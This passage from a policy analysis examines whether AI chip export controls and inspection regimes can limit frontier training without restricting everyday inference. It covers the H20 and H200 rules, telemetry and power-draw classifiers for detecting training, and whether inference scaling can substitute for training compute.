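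These corrections are all too small to close the hundredfold gap between light and heavy use, so the amount of use matters more than the hardware details. Whether light use fits under a limit still depends on the threshold. The 460 chips would take 17 years to reach 10^26, but only about two months to reach 10^24, where the MIRI draft would ban all training. They also far exceed the 16 chips that the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. Under a universal cap like that one, even the light fleet would probably be housed in monitored buildings. The heavy fleet could be housed there too and serve customers as long as the inspectors were satisfied.

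Under selective denial, the denying states rely on limiting the number of chips, rather than on inspections, to prevent large training runs. Suppose they allowed the country 3,200 H100s, about as many as it takes to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. Each worker could then have about 69,000 tokens a day, slightly more than the current world average per person and about a fourteenth of the heavy figure. That would cover the fraud filter, the hospital scans, the ministry's chatbot and a fair amount of office work, but not a workforce in which most people direct agents. To allow that, the denying states would have to supply enough chips to train a large model within days or weeks.

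## Chips that can both train and run models

The chips that fill most data centres handle both training and inference, because both consist largely of multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. An operator can move a cluster from serving customers to training by loading different software. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory, as well suited to both. Some makers sell chips built mainly for inference, which would make it easier to restrict training without restricting inference.

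Sellers cannot see whether a chip is training or running models after they ship it. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that exporters have no feasible way to monitor use inside China, where a buyer can quietly pass chips to someone else. Chip controls must therefore rely on what a seller can check before shipment, such as the chip's features and the size of the order.

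The United States has tried several such limits on China since 2022. They are the best test available, but an imperfect one, because Washington never promised to restrict only training. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave as reasons military planning, weapons design and surveillance, which mostly involves running finished models. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) objected to China's "development and deployment" of advanced models, though the bureau also wrote that it wanted to avoid harming trade for civil uses.

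### Slower links between chips

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it passed limits on both processing speed and data transfer to and from other chips. The speed limit was equal to a TPP of 4,800, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the transfer limit as 600 gigabytes per second. The transfer limit made technical sense because training a large model depends on fast links between chips much more than inference does.

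Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips but otherwise the same speed. It was nearly as good as the H100 for ordinary inference and good enough for advanced training. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by having chips exchange less data or calculate while the data is moving. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips it could buy legally, most of them H800s and H20s (a later Nvidia chip for China).

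A much stricter limit might have worked better. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on exempting sets of up to 256 chips that could communicate freely among themselves but send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second from outside. A set of 256 H100s, running a model with 40 billion active parameters at 20% utilisation, would process about 630,000 tokens a second. That is about 2.5 megabytes of plain text per second, so the limit would hardly affect customers. Training across several sets would be slow, because sending one full update for a simple 40-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 80 seconds. A single set would need about three years to reach 10^25 operations.

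The proposal has weaknesses. Some training methods rarely exchange results, and in reinforcement learning separate sets of chips could produce the model's attempts independently. Buyers might also break the lock, so the bureau asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent. It later allowed chip sales without requiring such a lock.

### Slower arithmetic

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its limit on links between chips with a reliance on processing speed, after learning that chips outside the 2022 limits could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence to be shipped anywhere in China. Slower chips could also be controlled if they had a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise, a buyer could have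 replaced one large chip with several small ones.

The rule exempted chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 that makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which spared most gaming hardware. The lower tier of controls covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly avoided both sets of thresholds. The table uses the makers' published specifications.

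| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | Memory speed, trillion bytes per second | Link speed, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, it generates 20% more tokens per second at peak than the H100, which is close to the difference in memory speed. A buyer who chooses H20s over H100s therefore gets about an eighth of the training capacity for the same capacity to generate text. Nvidia's other chips designed for China separate training from running models less effectively.

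Even so, a buyer can make up for slow chips by purchasing more, and the H20 has full-speed links between chips. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s. In a single cluster at 40% utilisation, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

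The H20 is also less helpful for some ordinary uses than the comparison of peak speeds suggests. It generates text quickly but processes long prompts much more slowly than an H100, so it would suit a ministry's chatbot better than many coding agents running at once.

Better memory can separate training from inference only up to a point, because heavy use takes a lot of arithmetic on any chip. Just enough chips to serve the heavy users in the ten-million-worker example could also complete 10^25 training operations in about two weeks if they had good links between them.

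### Smaller clusters

Another approach is to allow the chips but limit how many can work together. Since 2022, US rules have barred sellers from supplying many kinds of chip for a "supercomputer" in China without a licence. The definition KPMG quotes covers systems that can reach 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic (2 × 10^17 operations per second), or 100 petaflops in 64-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 20 metres square and three metres high.

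The Institute for Progress puts the limit at about 2,700 H20s per data centre. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take 10 weeks to perform 10^24 operations and two years to perform 10^25. They could also generate short answers about as fast as 3,200 H100s. In theory, this rule comes closest to restricting only training, because inference is easy to spread over many sites.

The weakness of limiting cluster size is that the seller has to know how the buyer will arrange the chips. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress thought it unlikely that they would spread the chips across the about 500 separate data centres needed to obey the rule. It also calculated that Tencent had probably already built a cluster above the limit to train a large model.

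Developers might also split one training run across several permitted clusters. Experts convened by Tang and Tran discussed similar limits for rented computing and said that if a job could run on ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. For the H20, that would mean 270 chips per site. A hospital group could manage with so few, but a large cloud company would have to spread its equipment across thousands of buildings.

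On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20 chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes the company's statement that the reason was the risk of the chips being used in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government was worried about large clusters, but it restricted the chip for every buyer, including those who wanted it only for inference. One of its criteria, memory speed, matters more for generating answers than for training.

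The administration reversed the restriction after three months, although the chip had not changed. In July it assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, and it later announced a 15% fee on them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Fortune (2025) described the reversal as part of a trade truce with China.

### The dispute over inference chips

Opponents of H20 sales knew that the chip was poor at training, but they argued that inference had become strategically important too. The Institute for Progress pointed out that developers use inference to generate training data and the attempts used in reinforcement learning. Somala added that AI agents could soon do much of the research behind new models, so a country with more inference capacity could improve its models faster.

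If they are right, it is doubtful that chip controls can target only training. A government that wants to slow training would have to restrict inference as well, and ordinary users would lose the same chips. To restrict inference, the Institute for Progress suggested either a limit on memory speed or a ban on data-centre AI chips packaged with the fast memory that the United States already restricts as a separate component. Either measure would cover most of the chips that companies use to serve large models.

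Somala goes further and wants to restrict ordinary use too. He divides the competition with China into developing advanced capabilities and spreading them through the economy, and wants controls to constrain both. On that view, keeping a bank from getting enough chips to run its models is part of the intended effect.

Supporters of sales had other reasons. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and his allies thought tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American hardware. That argument would justify sales whether Chinese companies used the chips for training or for inference. It would also allow Washington to withhold chips later, once China's dependence gave it leverage. Chinese banks and hospitals benefited from the sales,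 but neither side treated their access as a matter of principle.

It is doubtful that importing chips would keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves imports selectively, sometimes requiring the buyer to purchase domestic chips too, and has warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They expect China to rely on imported chips temporarily while it expands its own production.

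Restricting inference chips would also take a long time to have its full effect. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may retain 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance, so chips that companies bought years ago remain useful. The delay would soften the effect of a sudden ban on ordinary users. It also gives a government that considers inference dangerous a reason to impose the ban early, before it knows how dangerous inference will become.

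### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had normally refused licences for such chips, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside both limits, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies.

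These limits do little to separate training from inference. Relative to its memory speed, an H200 supplies more than five times as much arithmetic as an H20. The United States had gone from allowing sales of a chip that favoured inference to allowing sales of one that was very good at both. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the change by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

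Most of the conditions listed by the law firm Baker McKenzie concern who uses the chips and whether American buyers get theirs first, and none limits the size of a training run. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the buyer must keep out military and other prohibited users, including those who connect remotely. Companies that rent out the chips must control access for both training and inference.

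The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide licensing requirements from the Biden administration, but it had not formally done so by January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie.

IAPS estimates that the 50% cap would allow about 890,000 chips, assuming US sales of a little under two million. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, gives nearly the same figure, which it says is more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Actual deliveries could be much lower. A tenth of the permitted chips, in one cluster at 40% utilisation, could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The cap limits how much computing China can buy, but it is far too high to prevent frontier training.

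### Shortages in China

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access to chips the main constraint on their ambitions. These statements are good evidence of a general shortage, but they do not show how much of it affects training and how much affects serving customers.

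The companies' purchases give a better indication of why they wanted the chips. Orders for the H20 rose sharply after DeepSeek released its popular models, according to Somala. Buyers who wanted chips only for training would have had little reason to spend $16 billion on a chip with 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. Some of those H20s may have gone into reinforcement learning or training clusters, but the companies probably also needed them to serve customers. IAPS likewise says that more H200s would let Chinese laboratories serve customers on a scale they can't currently reach.

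Chinese production is unlikely to end the shortage soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses deliberately generous assumptions, under which Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, produces 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are faster and its production is growing.

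American controls are only part of the cause of the shortage, since Beijing also discourages imports. Poor use of existing chips may also have contributed. Somala describes how Chinese companies stockpiled hardware in 2023 to build their own general models, then left much of it idle when they gave up. Those scattered chips were hard to use for training but could still run models, so the shortage may have been milder for ordinary uses than for frontier training.

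Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. If so, current conditions in China are a poor guide to what ordinary users would have if the controls worked.

Rhodium Group has estimated how the computing installed in the United States might compare with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they use abroad, under different US policies. In its first scenario, the US government takes a transactional approach and channels Chinese demand through American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. A US rule of November 2026 has already tightened the limits on remote access.

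| Rhodium scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that the lead in 2027 would be about sixfold in its second scenario, which lacks strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would therefore roughly halve the computing available to Chinese firms, which fits Grunewald's estimate well. Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

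The comparison covers computing for all purposes, so a larger American lead leaves less for Chinese hospitals and factories as well as for frontier laboratories. Because China has about four times as many people as the United States, a twelvefold lead in total computing means a lead of nearly fifty times per person, though American data centres also serve many foreign customers. Chinese firms could protect their services by giving up some training, but the controls would not force them to, and they might well keep training and let customers wait.

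### How many chips a cap would have to allow

Supporters of selective denial could reply that the January 2026 cap is too high. With a low enough cap, a country might have enough chips to run models but too few to train a large one. This would avoid the need for a chip that does only one job.

The national cap would have to be about 8,000 H200s to keep a run of 10^26 operations from finishing in less than a year, assuming 40% utilisation, and about 800 for a run of 10^25. The number of people 8,000 chips could serve depends heavily on what the chips are used for. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million people a month with 100,000 H200s, or 8,000 people per chip. At 20% utilisation, the formula for inference gives each person about 27,000 tokens a day from a model with 40 billion active parameters. The next table applies the figure of 8,000 people per chip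 to countries of different sizes.

| People served | H200s needed | Time to train to 10^25 | Time to train to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,250 | 8 months | 6 years |
| 64 million | 8,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 800 million | 100,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 1.4 billion | 175,000 | 2 days | 17 days |

Demand for ordinary use grows with population, while a frontier training run takes the same computing in any country. A cap could therefore work for a small country that mostly uses chatbots. In China, any cap that left enough computing for the whole population's modest chatbot use would also allow a training run of 10^26 operations within weeks. Heavy use of agents causes the same problem in much smaller countries. At a million tokens per person a day, 8,000 H200s would serve only about 1.7 million people.

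The cap would also have to count chips the country already had, made itself or smuggled in. If those amounted to 4,000 H200s, sellers could supply only another 4,000. A separate cap for each buyer would help a hospital get its share, but buyers could pool their chips or order through several companies. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies for AI chips.

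Supplying chips like the H20 would leave more capacity for running models under a low cap. About 54,000 H20s have the same arithmetic speed as 8,000 H200s, so they would take just as long to train a model, but their combined memory speed is more than five times as high. This would let them generate many more short chatbot answers. The extra memory speed would help much less with agents that read long documents and large amounts of code, because arithmetic speed would remain the bottleneck.

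## Whether inspectors can tell training from everyday use

A cap on the number of chips limits everyday use as well as training, because any chip might be used for training. If inspectors could check what chips were doing, a country could hold enough of them for heavy use of agents and lose only the ability to do forbidden training runs. The MIRI draft agreement depends on such checks, and selective denial could use them too.

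### Checking declared work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early version of the idea. The low-level software that controls each AI chip, called firmware, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their snapshots came from a declared run. Chip-producing countries would also track every chip, so that nobody could build a secret stock. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

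Inspectors can detect secret training by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a company secretly trained a model on 3,200 of the 46,000 H100s in the heavy-use example, enough to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the logs were reliable, inspecting 64 random chips would give a 99% chance of finding at least one used in the training. To reach 10^24 operations in the same time, the company would need only 320 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 660 for the same chance of finding one. A lower limit on training therefore means more inspections for everyone.

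Reliable logs will not be available soon, and many older chips lack the security features needed to produce them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become common enough.

Later designs cover all of a data centre's work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describe designs in which operators would declare what their chips do. Inspectors would confirm as much of this as they could, then work out whether the unconfirmed chip time was enough for a forbidden run.

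The table shows how much chip time inspectors would have to confirm over 90 days for three of the fleets in the ten-million-worker example. It assumes the chips could spend all the unconfirmed time on training at 40% utilisation.

| H100s in the country | To rule out 10^24 | To rule out 10^25 | To rule out 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 29% | None | None |
| 46,000 | 99.3% | 93% | 29% |
| 250,000 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 87% |

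Inspectors checking 46,000 chips could rule out a training run of 10^26 operations by confirming what the chips were doing for less than a third of their time. If the limit were 10^24, as in the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to account for almost all of that time.

The most direct way to confirm a declared job is to run part of it again and compare the results. That requires a separate cluster that both sides trust not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring the chips from outside is easier. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the total amount of undeclared computing, although re-running declared work tightens it. Inspectors may have more success using power readings to identify the kind of work a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably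 be difficult against a determined state, but experiments in 2026 gave more encouraging results.

### Recognising training from outside

Training leaves physical traces because, unlike in inference, the chips also have to work backwards through the model and update its parameters.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for these traces in telemetry, the readings Nvidia chips already produce about their power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that were not training. It also worked well on types of chip missing from its examples, so inspectors might not need a new classifier for each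 type.

The telemetry reveals no parameters or customer data, but it passes through software that the operator controls. Inspectors could rely on it only if chips had tamper-resistant telemetry, which still has to be built. A cloud company checking its own customers is in a better position because it controls the machines.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power use without relying on the operator's software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models left out of its training data. Training was easiest to recognise from the brief dip in power when the software updated the parameters. An inspector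 could own such a probe, but would need physical access to the chips and would probably have to monitor them on site continuously.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, whereas a signature check learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one on a single H200. The baseline recordings covered the chip sitting idle and a small language model reading prompts and generating text. The check caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

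It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served requests for the rest, so the false-alarm rate for busy chips remains very uncertain. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a fleet of 46,000 chips would produce about 5,200 an hour, which is far too many. Because a frontier run needs thousands of chips at once, inspectors could perhaps respond only when many chips raised alarms together, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

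Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a signal that is strongest at large scale. In a typical large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls regularly. Ordinary inference usually lacks this rhythm because requests start and finish at different times. In simulated readings from a single meter, their detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining a whole day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

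These readings came from a mathematical model of a data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured power. They warn that ordinary inference with a regular rhythm, such as a large batch job, might set off the detector. The detector would also pick up permitted fine-tuning, and inspectors could not tell from the rhythm alone whether a run was above the legal limit.

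None of these experiments came close to the scale of a frontier run. The largest tests on real hardware used eight chips, and the model in Kimpson's experiment had only 168 million parameters. Some methods of disguising a workload also lower detection rates, and a signature check depends on baseline recordings that were made honestly.

If 97% accuracy carried over to a large fleet, it might be enough to enforce a high limit but not a low one. Suppose, as a crude worst case, that the 3% of work classified wrongly was all training. The fleet of 46,000 chips could then do about 4 × 10^24 operations of undetected training in 90 days. This is below the European Union's threshold for high-impact models, but four times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

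### What monitoring would cost ordinary users

Most people who use AI would hardly notice the monitoring, because they use models that run on someone else's chips. It would mainly burden organisations that run models on their own chips, which some do because their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere.

The number of businesses monitored would depend on the training limit. Baker and colleagues concentrate on owners of thousands of high-end chips, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. Hardly any banks or hospitals would be covered. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower training limit, so it would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It gives the example of three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, which a medium-sized company might own.

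Their limit also applies to memory, at 1,280 gigabytes per cluster. Ten H200s exceed it, as do 14 H20s with 96 gigabytes each, although the 14 H20s together have the arithmetic speed of only about two H100s. The memory rule therefore covers some small clusters that are useful for running models but poor at training them.

A hospital above the limit would have to register its chips. If it also had to move them to an approved site, patient data that had been kept in the building would have to leave. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until better technical checks were ready. Baker and colleagues add that owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough to monitor themselves.

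Some checks would expose commercial data more directly. Inspectors need the customers' prompts as well as the model to re-run a sample of inference, so the operator has to store those prompts. A bank's prompts might contain loan applications. Baker and colleagues propose protecting such data with secure clusters and confidential analysis, but much of this technology does not exist yet.

Power readings expose far less, but they still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design of AI models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves a whole cluster instead of monitoring each chip. Inspectors would still need further checks to establish what the cluster had done with the data.

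A signature check could also slow down changes in everyday use. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor's alarm was on almost the whole time. When the baseline left out prompt reading, which every chatbot has to do, the monitor flagged all of it. A bank that wanted to try a new model, or use its AI chips for a risk calculation, might therefore have to wait for inspectors to record the new work.

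Inspectors might need more than one visit to record baselines. In a small additional test, baselines recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson did not measure how the burden of recording would grow for an operator with many models and constantly changing demand.

Organisations that train their own models would face longer delays. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to wait for the inspectors' permission to start a run above 10^22 operations, and could then make small changes only if the coalition's technical body had approved them in advance. A large AI company could hire staff to handle the approvals, but a hospital group might decide that training its own model was no longer worth the trouble.

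### Training that looks like inference

Workload classification depends on training and inference being different kinds of work, but the two are becoming less distinct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating the model's attempts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which a small group of machines updated the parameters while a larger group generated the attempts. A classifier would be correct to label the larger group's work as inference, even though it was part of a training run.

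Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, which settles how it would be classified legally. Inspectors would still have to work out which inference was part of a training run and which served customers.

Inspectors could look for some differences between training and everyday use. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), customers' requests arrive at times the operator doesn't control, while a training program launches its own batches and returns to the same tasks. Reinforcement learning also changes the model repeatedly, whereas a model serving customers tends to stay the same for a long time. A power meter cannot show who sent a request, and it may not show that a chip has received new parameters. Inspectors might therefore need to see the network traffic or the model itself, which would expose more of an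 honest company's business.

The production of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for use in training another, is harder to identify. The first model's parameters don't change while it writes, and the work can be the same as producing reports for a customer. Inspectors might recognise the later training run but miss the computing used to write the text. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable. Developers can also spread training over several sites, so inspectors may have to combine evidence from all of them.

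### Selling monitored chips

Inspections under a universal cap are mutual. An excluded state would need a different bargain, in which it admitted inspectors in exchange for being able to buy chips. Shavit suggested that the United States and China might prevent or reverse export restrictions if they could agree on permitted uses and verify them. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries and bring American companies more revenue.

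Suppliers would also have to consider that the buyer might expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The fleet in the heavy-use example could then reach 10^25 operations within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke their own agreement might similarly leave the others little time to respond. Better detection would not remove this risk, because the country would no longer be hiding anything. Monitoring can help banks and hospitals in an excluded state only if suppliers accept the risk and sell that state the chips.

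## Whether more computing at the time of use can replace training

Even perfect inspections would enforce only the limit on training. Inference scaling means using more computing each time a model runs. If people can use it to make a permitted model perform like a forbidden one, the limit protects less than it appears to, and governments will be tempted to restrict everyday use as well.

There are two common ways to use more computing when a model is run. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it break up a problem and correct its own mistakes. Alternatively, a model attempts a problem many times, and a person or program picks out a correct attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 give 99%. But the person or program has to recognise the correct attempt,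 which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check and hard for a business strategy.

### Ord's rule

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, warned in the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling, which means using more computing when a model is run, threatened to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Eight months later, he softened this conclusion in a second version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), which said inference scaling would complicate that approach.

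Both versions distinguish two uses of extra inference. A company can use it at deployment, when a model is answering a customer, and pay for the extra computing with every answer. It can also use it during training, by having a model produce better work than usual and training the next model on that work. The company then pays for the extra computing once, and the next model may give better answers at no extra cost.

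For deployment, the essay from Forethought gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

"Effective" training compute is the amount a model would need to perform as well without the extra inference. Under the rule, using 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude more, is equivalent to increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. With that much inference, a model trained with 10^24 operations, the most the MIRI draft would allow, should perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. If the rule held that far, a model that was legal under the strictest proposal would perform like one above every threshold in current law.

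The figure of 0.7 comes from estimates that using 10 times as much inference compute is equivalent to using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. Over four orders of magnitude of inference, these estimates range from 10^26 to 10^28, so the rule is only a rough guide even where it applies.

### Checking the exchange rate

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* summarises the early estimates by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who compared several techniques in 2023, before reasoning models existed. With repeated attempts that were easy to check, a developer could save up to three orders of magnitude of training compute by using six more orders of magnitude on inference. When attempts were hard to check, a developer could save at most one order of magnitude, by using 1.45 more on inference. For programs that search through possible moves in a game,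 developers could trade training and inference compute equally, up to 1.6 orders of magnitude each way. Of these techniques, only repeated attempts with easy checking could make use of 10,000 times the inference compute, though developers can often combine techniques to go further.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the idea on newer models during a fellowship at MIRI. The analysis used the number of tokens each model generated, estimates of training compute, and public scores on four tests, which covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, very hard questions from a broad range of subjects, and reasoning over long documents. In every half-year period, each further increase in tokens improved scores by less. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

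To score 70% on the science test, one group of models needed about 111,300 tokens, while models with roughly a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That is about 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference to offset one order of magnitude less training. Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4, which would match Ord's rule almost exactly, because one divided by 1.4 is about 0.7. By these token counts, inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than the reported figure implies. The table applies the different rates to Ord's example.

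| Rate | Ten times the inference is worth | A 10^24 model with 10,000 times the inference performs like |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, low estimate | 3 times the training | 10^26 |
| Forethought, rule of thumb | 5 times the training | 6 × 10^26 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 5 times the training | 7 × 10^26 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 7 times the training | 3 × 10^27 |
| Ord, high estimate | 10 times the training | 10^28 |

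Tokens are also a poor measure of computing, because smaller models use less computing per token. Under the usual training recipe, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters, so it needs about three times as many operations per token. The smaller model's 14-fold increase in tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computing. Some recent models differ less in size. For two OpenAI models whose training compute differs ninefold, a token costs only 1.4 times as much with the larger one. At that ratio, the smaller model would need about ten times the computing.

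These figures are rough because they come from one score on one test and developers rarely publish their training compute. Each group of models also spans roughly a threefold range of training compute, so the real gap between the two groups could be well above or below tenfold. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* adds that software built around a model, such as tools it can call, can improve results without changing the model. Plain test scores leave out most of that improvement.

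### Where extra inference stops helping

The last column of the table assumes that a model can make good use of 10,000 times as much inference, which most can't. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising, and sometimes fell, beyond a certain number of tokens. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score. On this evidence, Ord's example is unlikely to hold for a single long answer. But the analysis did not cover repeated attempts, where the early estimates showed the most scope for substitution.

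Ord points to OpenAI's o3 as a sign that plateaus might disappear. It used 10,000 times as much computing on a set of visual puzzles as the company's smallest reasoning model. The two versions of o3 on the chart scored 76% and 88%, while the small early models scored between 8% and 13%. But these were different models, and much of the improvement probably came from better training.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, largely by teaching them to use longer outputs productively. A limit on training that counts reinforcement learning therefore also restricts what people can gain from inference.

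On most of the tests, however, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Scher and colleagues list a breakthrough that makes much better use of inference as a major risk to their agreement, partly because it could come with little warning.

The two OpenAI models fall on either side of the MIRI draft's limit. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about 5.5 × 10^23 operations and gpt-oss-120b with about 4.9 × 10^24. It released them on the same day, and each can reason at several levels of effort. The larger model scored higher on every test, but which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the test. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

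This result is encouraging for supporters of a training limit. In customer service, an ordinary use, the permitted model could partly make up for its smaller training run by reasoning for longer. Extra reasoning helped it much less in scientific programming, which is closer to the work that worries supporters. The smaller model gained least mostly on hard, long tasks, which suggests the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training best on such tasks. A theoretical paper, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), also finds that extra inference beats extra training only when the task is easy enough and the method of choosing among answers is good. Still, the gpt-oss comparison uses only two effort levels per model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

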